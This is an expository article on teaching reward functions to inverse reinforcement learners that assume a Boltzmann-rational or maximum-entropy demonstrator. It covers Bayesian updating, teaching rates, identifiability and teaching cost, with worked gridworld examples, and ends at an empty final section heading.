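# Teaching reward functions to learners who assume a noisily rational demonstrator

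## Learning a reward from a demonstrator who makes mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The answer is a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a number for how good it is. The evidence is usually a set of recorded demonstrations of the task. Researchers took up the problem largely because reward functions are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A designer can easily reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but has to tune by trial and error how far behind one car and ahead of the next it should merge. Recordings of drivers who merge well could replace much of that tuning.

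In most of this work, the demonstrator is simply doing the task. A teacher, by contrast, already knows the reward and can choose which demonstrations the learner sees. Many learners assume that the demonstrator usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, which makes the teacher's choice harder than if they took every demonstration as flawless. For such a learner, a demonstration makes some rewards more believable and others less, but never completely rules one out. How the teacher should account for this depends on the exact form of the learner's assumption.

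### States, features and rewards

The standard description of a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total discounted reward. The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward.

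For example, a walker starts at the bottom left of a field of six squares, arranged in two rows of three, and wants to reach the top right. The walker can only move one square right or one square up at a time, every move works as intended, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The top left square, directly above the start, is muddy. Three routes lead to the goal, each three moves long. One goes up first, through the mud, and then right twice. The other two stay dry, going either right, up, right or right, right, up.

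A separate reward for every square is practical for a field of six squares but not for a road network, so most work describes each state by a few features and makes the reward a weighted sum of them. Here the features are "muddy" and "goal", and the reward weights θ set the value of each, for instance −1 for mud and 10 for the goal. The feature counts μ(ξ) of a demonstration ξ are the discounted totals of each feature along the way. The first route has one mud and one goal, and the other two have no mud and one goal. The total reward of a demonstration is then θ·μ(ξ), which is 9 for the muddy route and 10 for a dry one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses linear rewards of this kind. With such a reward, a policy whose expected feature counts equal the demonstrator's also earns the same expected reward, whatever θ is.

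Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour when the rest of the decision process is known. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour and found an ambiguity that remains today: many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If the walker takes a dry route, the mud weight could be −1, −100 or even 0, since a walker who doesn't care about mud has no reason to avoid dry routes. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour.

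Assuming perfect behaviour also means that a single mistake can make the learner reject the correct reward function. Suppose a walker who dislikes mud steps in it once out of inattention. A perfect demonstrator who disliked mud would never do that, so the learner has to rule out a dislike of mud. A model of a noisy demonstrator avoids this by giving every action some probability.

### Two models of a noisy demonstrator

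The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses one action at a time, with probability

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s,a′)).

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the demonstrator favors better actions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this likelihood to the field, writing α for β and describing it as the learner's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of its action probabilities and its transition probabilities, and the latter don't depend on θ. The formula is slightly odd because Q* is calculated as if the demonstrator will act optimally from the next step onward, even though under the same model the demonstrator is still prone to mistakes at that step.

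Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from whole trajectories instead. Many probability distributions over routes have the same average feature counts as the demonstrations, and some of them favour one route over another for no reason that the features supply. The principle of maximum entropy picks the most evenly spread distribution that still matches the counts. When transitions are deterministic, the solution is

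P(ξ | θ) = exp(β θ·μ(ξ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_ξ′ exp(β θ·μ(ξ′)).

Z(θ) sums over every possible trajectory, and the weights θ appear in the derivation as the multipliers that enforce the match. The original formula has no β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. Under this model, two trajectories with equal reward are always equally likely.

Under the Boltzmann model, equally good routes needn't be equally probable. If mud is worth 0, all three routes across the field are equally good, and the maximum-entropy demonstrator takes each with probability 1/3. The Boltzmann demonstrator first chooses between up and right, which are equally good, so it goes up half the time. Going up leads only to the muddy route, which therefore has probability 1/2. Going right leads to a second fork, where the demonstrator again chooses evenly, so each dry route has probability 1/4. Ziebart and colleagues used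 a three-path example with the same proportions to argue against models that choose action by action. Such models divide probability at each fork, so a route with few forks gets more than its share. The best policy may not even be the most probable one. The probabilities also depend on the direction of travel, and from goal to start the muddy route's probability drops to 1/4.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a baseline that assumed drivers take the fastest road. The two noisy models differed more in the average log probability they gave to the recorded routes, which was −6.85 for the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 for the action-by-action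 model. This is the measure that matters for a learner who updates on probabilities. The evidence is limited to taxi drivers in one city, on a road network where actions have predictable outcomes.

### When actions have uncertain outcomes

Where transitions are random, the 2008 model multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) pointed out that the original argument for this step was heuristic, and derived the same formula rigorously. But the formula still treats a lucky outcome as if the agent could choose it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) illustrates this with an agent who can walk a long, safe path to a goal worth 1 or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends somewhere worth −100.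 The shortcut is much worse on average, but the model scores the lucky trajectory separately and adjusts its score for luck only by adding the logarithm of one half. If the discount factor is small enough, so that arriving early matters a lot, the model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut.

The causal-entropy version fixes this by spreading out only what the demonstrator controls. It maximizes the entropy of each action given the state the demonstrator is in at that moment, and leaves the entropy of the outcomes alone. The resulting policy looks like the Boltzmann one with a "soft" value in place of Q*:

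P(a | s, θ) = exp(β (Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))), where V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q_soft(s,a)),

and Q_soft(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V_soft of the next state. Where Q* looks ahead to the single best continuation, Q_soft gives credit for having several good ones. In the field with harmless mud and β = 1, going right leaves two ways onward and going up leaves one, so right is worth log 2 more and gets probability 2/3. Each route comes out at 1/3 again. With deterministic transitions, a fixed start and no discounting, as here, the causal version and the trajectory formula always agree. With γ below 1 they can part: going right would be worth only γ log 2 more than going up, and the muddy route would get more than 1/3.

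The noise doesn't have to represent error. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces closely related softmax formulas in econometrics, where the usual interpretation is that people choose optimally given facts the observer can't see, such as whether the walker was wearing boots that day.

### Updating on a demonstration

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior P(θ) over rewards and turns it into a posterior by Bayes' rule:

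P(θ | ξ) = P(ξ | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(ξ | θ′) P(θ′).

Transition probabilities appear in every term of the Boltzmann version and cancel. For several demonstrations the learner multiplies their likelihoods together.

Suppose the learner considers just two possibilities, that mud lowers the reward by 1 and that mud makes no difference. It gives each a prior probability of 0.5 and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The walker goes right, up, right. If mud lowers the reward, going right at the start earns 1 more than going up, so its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731. At the second square the two moves are equally good, so the walker goes up with probability 0.5. The last move is forced. The likelihood is therefore 0.731 × 0.5 = 0.366. If mud makes no difference, the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The posterior probability that mud lowers the reward is 0.366 / (0.366 + 0.25), or 59%, up from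 50% before this one dry walk.

The same sum for other values of β, for the other model and for a walk through the mud gives these probabilities that mud is costly:

| β | Boltzmann, dry walk | Boltzmann, muddy walk | Maximum entropy, dry walk | Maximum entropy, muddy walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 59% | 35% | 56% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.3% | 60% | 1.0% |
| toward infinity | 67% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

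At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and the learner learns nothing from watching. At β = 1, an option worth one unit more than another is e times as likely, or about 2.7 times. Doubling every weight in θ and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. As β grows without limit, the demonstrator becomes perfect, and a single muddy walk rules out the hypothesis that mud lowers the reward. At any finite β, no finite set of demonstrations can rule it out. Even a perfect demonstrator can't raise the learner's confidence that mud lowers the reward above 67% with the dry walk, because a walker who doesn't care about mud often stays dry too. This limit comes from the long-standing ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning rather than from noise.

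Realistic problems have a continuum of possible rewards, which makes the denominator in Bayes' rule intractable. Ramachandran and Amir avoided computing it by using a sampling algorithm that needs only the ratio of the posterior at two points. They also proved that a learner loses the least reward on average if it acts optimally for the posterior mean of the reward. A learner following this rule can therefore act differently from how it would under the reward it considers most likely. In the field, after a muddy walk at β = 1, the Boltzmann learner considers mud more likely than not to be harmless, but its mean weight for mud is −0.35, so it still avoids mud.

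Ziebart and colleagues' learner keeps a single θ, the one that makes the demonstrations most likely, instead of computing a posterior. It finds θ by adjusting the weights until the expected feature counts under the model equal the counts in the demonstrations. A learner can also put the maximum-entropy likelihood into Bayes' rule, as the table does. The term "maximum-entropy learner" can mean either kind.

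### Where such learners are at work

Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume the demonstrator is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or a maximizer of causal entropy. Bayesian methods were long confined to small problems. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) kept the Boltzmann likelihood and got it to work on simulated highway driving and two Atari games, including training from raw pixels, which had never been done before with a Bayesian method. They note that the systems used on real roads and robots generally keep one best estimate of the reward. The largest published case that Rawat and Rust know of is route recommendation in Google Maps, where a reward function with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110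 million trips, improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Other recent work applies the same models more widely. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the maximum-entropy approach to payment fraud. *X-KD* (2026) draws on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with a Boltzmann policy, to distill large language models, that is, to train one model to reproduce the abilities of another. The set-up in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) is the closest to a lesson. The agent sees one demonstration, uses maximum-entropy reasoning to infer the demonstrator's goal, and then has to pursue that goal with no further training. The choice of demonstration matters a good deal because the agent sees only one.

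### The teacher

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) adds a teacher to this setting. The teacher knows the true weights θ* and the learner's prior and likelihood, including β. The teacher can communicate only by demonstrations, and so can't state θ* or correct the learner's guesses. The learner assumes that the demonstrator is doing the task rather than teaching it, and updates by the formulas above. Such a learner is called literal, and every learner below is literal unless stated otherwise. Learners who know they are being taught reason differently and need separate treatment.

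A teacher who knows the learner's prior and likelihood can work out in advance what the learner would conclude from each possible demonstration. Suppose that mud actually makes no difference. The three routes are then equally good for someone who only wants to cross the field, but the teacher's choice of route affects what the learner concludes. After a dry walk, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 assigns the truth a probability of 41%, which is lower than its prior. After a walk through the mud, it assigns 65%, and after a second muddy walk, 78%.

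## Why no set of demonstrations makes a noisy learner certain

A learner who takes every demonstration as flawless learns by elimination. When it sees the demonstrator choose action a in state s, it discards every reward that would have made some other action b better. With linear rewards, the survivors of the comparison with b satisfy

θ·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s,a) is the expected feature counts from taking a in s and following the demonstrator's policy afterward. Geometrically, the inequality cuts the space of weight vectors in half through the origin and keeps one side. In a task with finitely many states and actions there are only finitely many such cuts, so a finite set of demonstrations can make them all. What remains is every reward for which the demonstrator's policy is optimal.

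In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) consider a grid of six squares with an exit at the top left, a grey square beside it and white squares elsewhere (γ = 0.9). The optimal policy avoids the grey square even from the top right corner, where the detour is longest. The reward functions consistent with this policy are those where white's reward is at most zero and grey's is at most 2.539 times white's. So if white's reward is −1, grey's is at most −2.539. One demonstration from the top right corner establishes both constraints. A demonstration from the square below the grey one, where avoiding grey takes no extra steps, shows only that white's reward is at most zero and that grey's is no higher than white's.

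Elimination can also be written as Bayesian inference. In *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, Zhu (2013) gives every candidate the same prior probability and gives an example zero likelihood under any candidate it contradicts. The posterior is then uniform over the candidates that fit all the examples. The target's teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that leaves only the target.

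Brown and Niekum's Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT) algorithm is based on elimination. It computes the teacher's optimal policy, lists the cuts that define the set of rewards agreeing with it, and uses linear programming to drop the redundant ones. It then generates candidate demonstrations from every starting state and repeatedly picks the one that adds the most missing cuts. On 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features, SCOT picked about 17 state-action pairs on average and took about a second. The learner then chose wrongly in 0.7% of states. An older algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes chooses demonstrations to shrink the volume of the surviving rewards. In its most careful setting, it stopped after about 8 pairs and took almost three hours, and the learner chose wrongly in 19% of states. It stops too early because of ties. If the teacher shows two equally good actions in one state,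 the surviving rewards can all lie on a plane, which has zero volume however many rewards it contains.

### Evidence adds up

With a finite β, the learner can't eliminate anything. If a state offers k actions and the best is worth at most G more than the worst, a Boltzmann demonstrator takes each of them with probability at least exp(−βG)/k, which is never zero. A demonstration can only shift the odds between the true reward θ* and a rival θ′. In logarithms, the shifts add up:

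log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ_i log [P(ξ_i | θ*) / P(ξ_i | θ′)].

Each term in the sum is a log-likelihood ratio. Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2019) prove in *Active Hypothesis Testing* that if no single observation has a log-likelihood ratio larger than B, then N observations can't move the log odds of the truth by more than NB, however many rivals it has. Certainty would therefore take infinitely many observations.

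Suppose that mud gives the walker a reward of −1, and that the learner's only other hypothesis is a reward of +1. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 expects the first step to go right with probability 0.731 under the true hypothesis and 0.269 under the false one. The rest of a dry walk is equally likely under both, so a dry walk is exactly e times likelier under the true hypothesis and adds 1 to its log odds. From even odds, n dry walks bring the probability of the true hypothesis to 1/(1 + e⁻ⁿ), which is 73% after one walk, 88% after two, 95.3% after three, 98.2% after four and 99.3% after five. Passing 99.9% takes seven walks, and getting the probability of the false hypothesis below one in a million takes 14.

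In this example, the log-likelihood ratio of a dry walk equals β. One walk at β = 5 therefore gives as much evidence as five walks at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the teacher needs 46 walks to raise the learner's confidence above 0.99.

The same arithmetic appears in one of Zhu's examples, where the teacher must convey which of two overlapping bell curves is correct. The curves have variance 1/2 and are centred on −1/4 and 1/4. An example at position x adds −x to the log odds of the left-hand curve, so n copies of the example −1 again give that curve a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ⁿ). Repetition raises this probability because the learner treats every example as an independent draw. Zhu notes that a teacher's examples are not independent draws, but that this learner doesn't know it.

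### Many rivals at once

With more than one rival, a demonstration that counts against one may favour another, so the teacher may need a mixture. How fast the best mixture works follows from a short derivation. Suppose the learner considers finitely many rewards, and the teacher shows N demonstrations, of which a share q(ξ) are copies of ξ. The evidence against a rival θ′ is then N times

E(q, θ′) = Σ_ξ q(ξ) log [P(ξ | θ*) / P(ξ | θ′)].

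In the long run, the rival with the least evidence against it holds the learner back. The best mixture makes that smallest amount as large as possible, which gives the rate

v = max_q min_θ′ E(q, θ′).

Let p be the prior probability of θ*. After N demonstrations, the odds against the truth are

Σ_θ′ (P(θ′)/p) exp(−N E(q, θ′)).

Under the best mixture, E is at least v for every rival, so these odds are at most ((1 − p)/p) exp(−Nv). Under any mixture, some rival θ′ has an E of at most v, and that rival alone makes the odds at least (P(θ′)/p) exp(−Nv). Both bounds shrink at the same rate, so the teacher needs about log(1/δ)/v demonstrations to reduce the error to δ, plus a number that depends on the prior and on rounding the shares to whole demonstrations but not on δ.

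Someone who is simply doing the task produces ξ with probability P(ξ | θ*), and the teacher could use this distribution as the mixture. E(q, θ′) is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the rival's, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Since v is the maximum over all mixtures, it is at least the smallest of these divergences. In the long run, the best mixture therefore teaches at least as fast as simply doing the task. The divergence is positive whenever a rival's distribution differs from the true one, so if every rival's does, v is positive and some mixture will work.

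For a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 who gives equal prior probability to mud being worth −1, 0 and +1, the rates are:

| True worth of mud | Best mixture | v | Rate from random sampling | Walks needed to pass 99% with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | all dry | 0.380 | 0.111 | 13 |
| 0 | half dry, half muddy | 0.120 | 0.120 | 46 |
| +1 | all muddy | 0.380 | 0.111 | 13 |

When mud matters, the teacher informs the learner more than three times as fast as a demonstrator who is just crossing the field, but has no advantage when mud doesn't matter. In that case, a dry walk makes the learner suspect that the walker dislikes mud, and a muddy walk makes the learner suspect that the walker likes it. The teacher can do no better than alternate between the two, and an indifferent walker already takes each kind of route half the time.

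By the minimax theorem, v is also the smallest value an adversary can force by choosing a mixture of rivals before the teacher picks a demonstration. If the adversary puts equal weight on −1 and +1, every walk yields 0.120 on average, so no plan can guarantee more than 0.120.

The closest published results come from the theory of sequential experiments, which Chernoff founded. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli, 2012) analyzes a test in which, at each step, an experimenter picks the mixture of experiments that best separates the most likely hypothesis so far from its closest rival. The expected number of observations is about log(1/δ) divided by a max-min rate, and no test does better as the error goes to zero. Kartik and colleagues find the same rate when the experimenter fixes the number of experiments in advance and may declare the result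 inconclusive. A teacher picks the demonstration itself, but an experimenter picks only the experiment and not its outcome, so these formulas use a Kullback-Leibler divergence where v uses the log-likelihood ratio of the chosen demonstration.

The teacher can also more easily tell when to stop. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, compared limits of this kind with standard algorithms. When the task was to find the most accurate of several trained models, the largest part of the excess over the limit usually came from stopping rules far stricter than the stated δ required. The teacher can instead calculate the learner's posterior after each demonstration and stop once it is high enough.

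The derivation needs a finite set of rewards. If weights can vary continuously, some rival weights lie arbitrarily close to θ* and v drops to zero. The teacher then has to decide which rivals are different enough to be worth excluding.

### What a noisy learner can and can't identify

A learner can't tell apart two reward functions that give every demonstration the same probability, no matter how many demonstrations it sees. All three routes across the muddy field end at the goal, so the learner can't find out whether the goal is worth 10 or 1,000. Since doubling the weights θ has the same effect as doubling β, the learner can work out the scale of the weights only if it knows β.

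Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe everything that stays hidden when the demonstrator follows the causal-entropy model and the reward can be any table of states and actions. Take the demonstrator's policy π and choose any number V(s) for each state. Then the reward

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

produces exactly the policy π. With n states and k actions, the table has nk entries. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. Behaviour reveals how good an action is overall, but not how much of that is immediate reward and how much is the prospect of reaching a good state.

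In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a matching result that also covers the Boltzmann model. In their setting, the reward may also depend on where a move lands, and demonstrations can't reveal two kinds of change to it. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each move for some function Φ, so that the agent gets a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving. The other shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. A reward built from a few features usually can't express most of these changes, so less stays hidden from a learner who knows the features.

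Cao and colleagues show that two policies for the same reward identify it up to an added constant if they come from environments with sufficiently different transitions or discount factors. For the goal in the muddy field, the teacher could use a second field with a side gate, where how often the demonstrator leaves through the gate would depend on what the goal is worth. A fixed deadline can do the same within one environment if the final reward is known and the available paths vary enough, because the demonstrator's choices in the same state change as time runs out. These results assume perfect knowledge of the policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for finite data, but only for recovering one chosen representative of each family of equivalent rewards.

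In one respect, a noisy learner can find out more than a learner who assumes perfection. Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy identifies the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. A noisy policy also shows how much better the best action is, because the demonstrator makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward. For example, the optimal routes are the same whether mud is worth −1 or −2, but at β = 1 the Boltzmann demonstrator walks through the mud 27% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second.

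To convey −1 rather than −2, the teacher has to show some muddy walks. Each muddy walk adds 0.81 to the log odds of −1, while each dry walk subtracts 0.19. A teacher who shows only optimal walks will gradually convince the learner that mud is worse than it is. That does no harm in this field, but it could in a field where the only dry route is a long detour.

How much a demonstrator's mistakes reveal about the reward depends on the form of the noise. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts the noisily rational demonstrator with one who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. The second demonstrator makes large and small mistakes equally often, so the behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much.

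### What the guarantee for SCOT assumes

Brown and Niekum's main theorem is that, given error-free demonstrations, SCOT comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of optimal teaching for several kinds of learner, including the Bayesian learner of Ramachandran and Amir. That factor is questionable because it is the usual guarantee for a different task, making as many cuts as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. SCOT's task is to make all the cuts with as few demonstrations as possible, and the standard guarantee for greedy selection there is a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of cuts.

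The theorem also requires the single reward the learner settles on to lie strictly inside the surviving set, as a posterior mean normally does. Brown and Niekum argue that any surviving reward leads to optimal behaviour as long as it isn't constant across states. That condition excludes a reward of zero everywhere, which passes every cut, but it isn't quite strong enough. In their six-square grid, a reward of 0 for white and −1 for grey passes both cuts and isn't constant, yet it makes wandering around the white squares as good as leaving. A learner who breaks ties at random would waste time there.

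Another objection, from Lopes and Melo (2019) in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, is that the learner has to know the teacher's policy to make these cuts, because μ(s,a) depends on what the teacher does next. A Bayesian learner instead works out the best continuation separately for each candidate reward, and may then learn less from a single action. Suppose going right leads to a junction from which the walker can still get everything that going up offered, with no extra penalty. This learner then learns nothing from seeing the walker go right, although SCOT may count it as a cut. Showing the whole walk avoids the problem when actions have deterministic outcomes.

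The most important assumption is that β goes to infinity, which Brown and Niekum use in the appendix to prove the Bayesian case. In that limit, any reward that makes a demonstrated action suboptimal has a likelihood of zero. "Error-free" therefore has to describe the learner's beliefs as well as the teacher's actions, because a learner with β = 1 allows for mistakes even when the teacher makes none.

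Repeating SCOT's demonstrations can make such a learner less confident in the true reward. Suppose a path has two forks, the first between a puddle and dry ground and the second between gravel and grass. Under the true reward, the puddle costs 1 and gravel costs 0.1, so the optimal walk takes the dry ground and then the grass. Under a rival reward, the puddle costs 5 and gravel earns 0.1, so gravel is the better choice at the second fork. A learner who assumes a perfect demonstrator rejects the rival after one optimal walk. But a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 gives that walk a probability of 0.384 under the true reward and 0.472 under the rival, because the rival's higher puddle cost makes dry ground a much more likely choice at the first fork. After ten repetitions, a learner who started at even odds gives the true reward a probability of only 11%. Since v is positive, some mixture of walks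 would teach the true reward, but it has to include a walk through the puddle.

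## What counts as having taught a reward

Because a noisy learner never becomes certain, a teacher has to decide what outcome is good enough and how much effort it is worth. Zhu turns this decision into an optimization problem, in which the teacher picks the set of demonstrations D that minimizes

loss(D) + effort(D).

The loss measures how far the learner is from the target after seeing D. The effort covers preparing the examples, presenting them and taking them in. In the simplest case it is a fixed amount c per example. For Bayesian learners, Zhu uses the loss −log P(θ*|D), which is zero if the learner is certain of the true reward and grows without limit as the learner's probability for the true reward approaches zero. Zhu calls the sum of loss and effort the teaching impedance of D, and lower is better.

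The effort term keeps the teacher from giving the learner too many examples. In one of Zhu's examples, the target is a set of three probabilities and the learner's prior favours quite different ones. With no penalty for length, the lesson had grown to 3,215 examples when Zhu's program reached its computation limit. With a penalty of 0.3 per example, the lesson needed only ten.

### Choosing data for a known target

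The formula resembles ordinary estimation, where a statistician minimizes a measure of misfit plus a penalty, except that the teacher searches for data with θ* fixed, rather than for θ with the data fixed. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses this difference to distinguish machine learning, which optimizes a model, from machine teaching, which optimizes data.

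An estimator looking for the most probable θ can ignore the denominator of Bayes' rule, because it is the same for every θ. A teacher choosing D has to account for it, because it changes with D and includes the likelihood of D under every rival reward. On the path with the puddle and the gravel, the optimal walk is the most probable one under the true reward, with a probability of 0.384, yet it lowers the learner's confidence in that reward from 50% to 45%. A walk through the puddle and then over the grass has a probability of only 0.141 under the true reward, but it raises the learner's confidence to 98% because it is far less probable still under the rival.

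The classical teaching dimension is a special case of Zhu's problem. With a noiseless likelihood and a uniform prior, the learner rules out every candidate that doesn't fit D and considers the rest equally likely. If k candidates remain, the loss is log k and the impedance is log k + c|D|, where |D| is the number of examples. If c is small enough, eliminating the last wrong candidate always lowers the impedance. The best D is then a smallest set that leaves only the target, and its size is the teaching dimension.

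Any cost per example below 1/K is small enough, where K is the number of candidates at the start. Suppose k candidates remain. Eliminating the rivals takes at most k − 1 more examples, one per rival, which together cost less than (k − 1)/K, and this is at most 1 − 1/k. Eliminating them saves log k, which is always more. Zhu also gives a looser condition, that c be less than one divided by the teaching dimension. This works for logarithms to base 2 but not quite for natural ones. With two candidates and one example that separates them, a cost of 0.8 meets the condition, but showing no examples has an impedance of only log 2, or 0.69.

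When β is finite, the loss never reaches zero. The teacher therefore has to weigh effort against the learner's remaining doubt however small c is, and the best lesson gets longer without limit as c approaches zero.

### When to stop, and when not to start

Zhu's example of two overlapping bell curves shows the trade-off. The teacher wants to convey the left-hand curve, and an example at x adds −x to its log odds. Extreme examples would be the most persuasive, so Zhu restricts them to the range from −d to d. The teacher should then place every example at −d, and n of them have an impedance of

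log(1 + exp(−dn)) + cn.

Setting the derivative to zero gives n = (1/d) log(d/c − 1). For d = 1 and c = 0.1, this is log 9, or about 2.2, so the teacher should show two examples:

| Examples | Probability of the correct curve | Loss | Effort | Impedance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.1 | 0.413 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.2 | 0.327 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.3 | 0.349 |

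Another example lowers the loss at a rate of d times the probability the learner still assigns to the wrong curve. The teacher should stop when that probability falls to c/d, or 10% here, because the reduction in loss then no longer outweighs the penalty c for another example. Cutting c to 0.01 lowers this threshold to 1% but only raises the number of examples from two to five.

If the learner's initial doubt is c/d or less, the teacher should show no examples. For a learner who starts at even odds, this happens when c is at least d/2. The true threshold for c is a little lower because the teacher can't show part of an example. With d = 1, the first example reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.31, so it isn't worth showing if c is more than 0.38.

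The same arithmetic applies to the muddy field when mud is worth −1 and the only rival hypothesis is +1. A dry walk adds β to the log odds of the truth, so β takes the place of d. With a penalty of 0.1 per walk, the teacher should show two dry walks to a learner with β = 1 and one to a learner with β = 5. A learner with β = 0.1 assumes the walker's choices are nearly random, so the first walk would lower the loss by only 0.05, which is less than the penalty, and the teacher should show this learner no walks.

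These answers depend on c, an exchange rate between effort and log probability that there is no obvious way to set. Zhu and colleagues describe two formulations that don't need one. The teacher can fix an acceptable loss and minimize the effort, or fix an effort budget and minimize the loss. With β = 1, a teacher who wants the learner to be 95% confident needs three dry walks, and a teacher with time for only two can only get the learner to 88%.

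### Other definitions of success

The loss −log P(θ*|D) depends only on the probability of the exact true reward, θ*. If the rewards form a continuum, P(θ*|D) is a probability density, which has no upper limit. To teach a threshold on a line, Zhu's teacher shows one example just below it and one just above. The closer the two are, the higher the density at the threshold, so there is no best lesson unless the loss also includes an effort term that grows as the examples get harder to tell apart. If that term is c divided by the gap between the examples, the best gap is c.

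Other criteria look at what the learner will do. Let π_θ be the best policy for the reward θ, and μ(π) the expected feature counts of a policy. The regret from acting on θ when θ* is true is

L(θ) = θ*·(μ(π_θ*) − μ(π_θ)).

One criterion is the total posterior probability of rewards that lead to good behaviour, meaning every θ with L(θ) ≤ ε. Brown and Niekum instead look for the smallest set of demonstrations after which the single reward the learner settles on has regret at most ε. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) averages L(θ) over the learner's posterior, which gives the expected regret of a learner who draws a reward at random from it and acts on that reward.

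The teacher can also compare policies directly, for instance by counting the states in which the learner would choose a suboptimal action. If the policies are noisy, the teacher can measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their distributions over actions or trajectories.

### Acting on an uncertain belief

To predict a learner's regret, the teacher has to know how the learner turns a belief into a decision. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a game in which a robot first watches a person and then works alone for that person's benefit. Their second theorem, which extends the result of Ramachandran and Amir, is that the robot should then maximize the mean of the rewards it considers possible. The proof is short for linear rewards. The expected value of a policy π, averaged over the posterior, is

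E[θ·μ(π)] = E[θ]·μ(π),

so the best policy for the uncertain learner is the best policy for E[θ]. The theorem requires that the learner gets no more evidence. If it could still learn while acting, a worse action that revealed more about θ might be the better choice.

In their example, the robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. Suppose the robot has learned only that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely. The mean is 1/6, so the robot makes 90 staples. That is the best choice for any θ below 4/9, so the robot's remaining uncertainty doesn't make the result any worse for the person.

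Choi and Kim argue against using the posterior mean in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is a chain of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and otherwise left, and the other always returns to the left end. The first action is always optimal. The learner sees it demonstrated in every state and starts with a prior centred on the true rewards, but its posterior mean still leads it to stay at the left end, whereas the most probable reward leads to the optimal policy.

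Choi and Kim conclude that the most probable reward is the more robust estimate. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem concerns the average over all the rewards the learner considers possible, while their example fixes one true reward. A teacher also has one true reward, so the rule the learner actually follows is what matters to the teacher.

### Two learners who know different things

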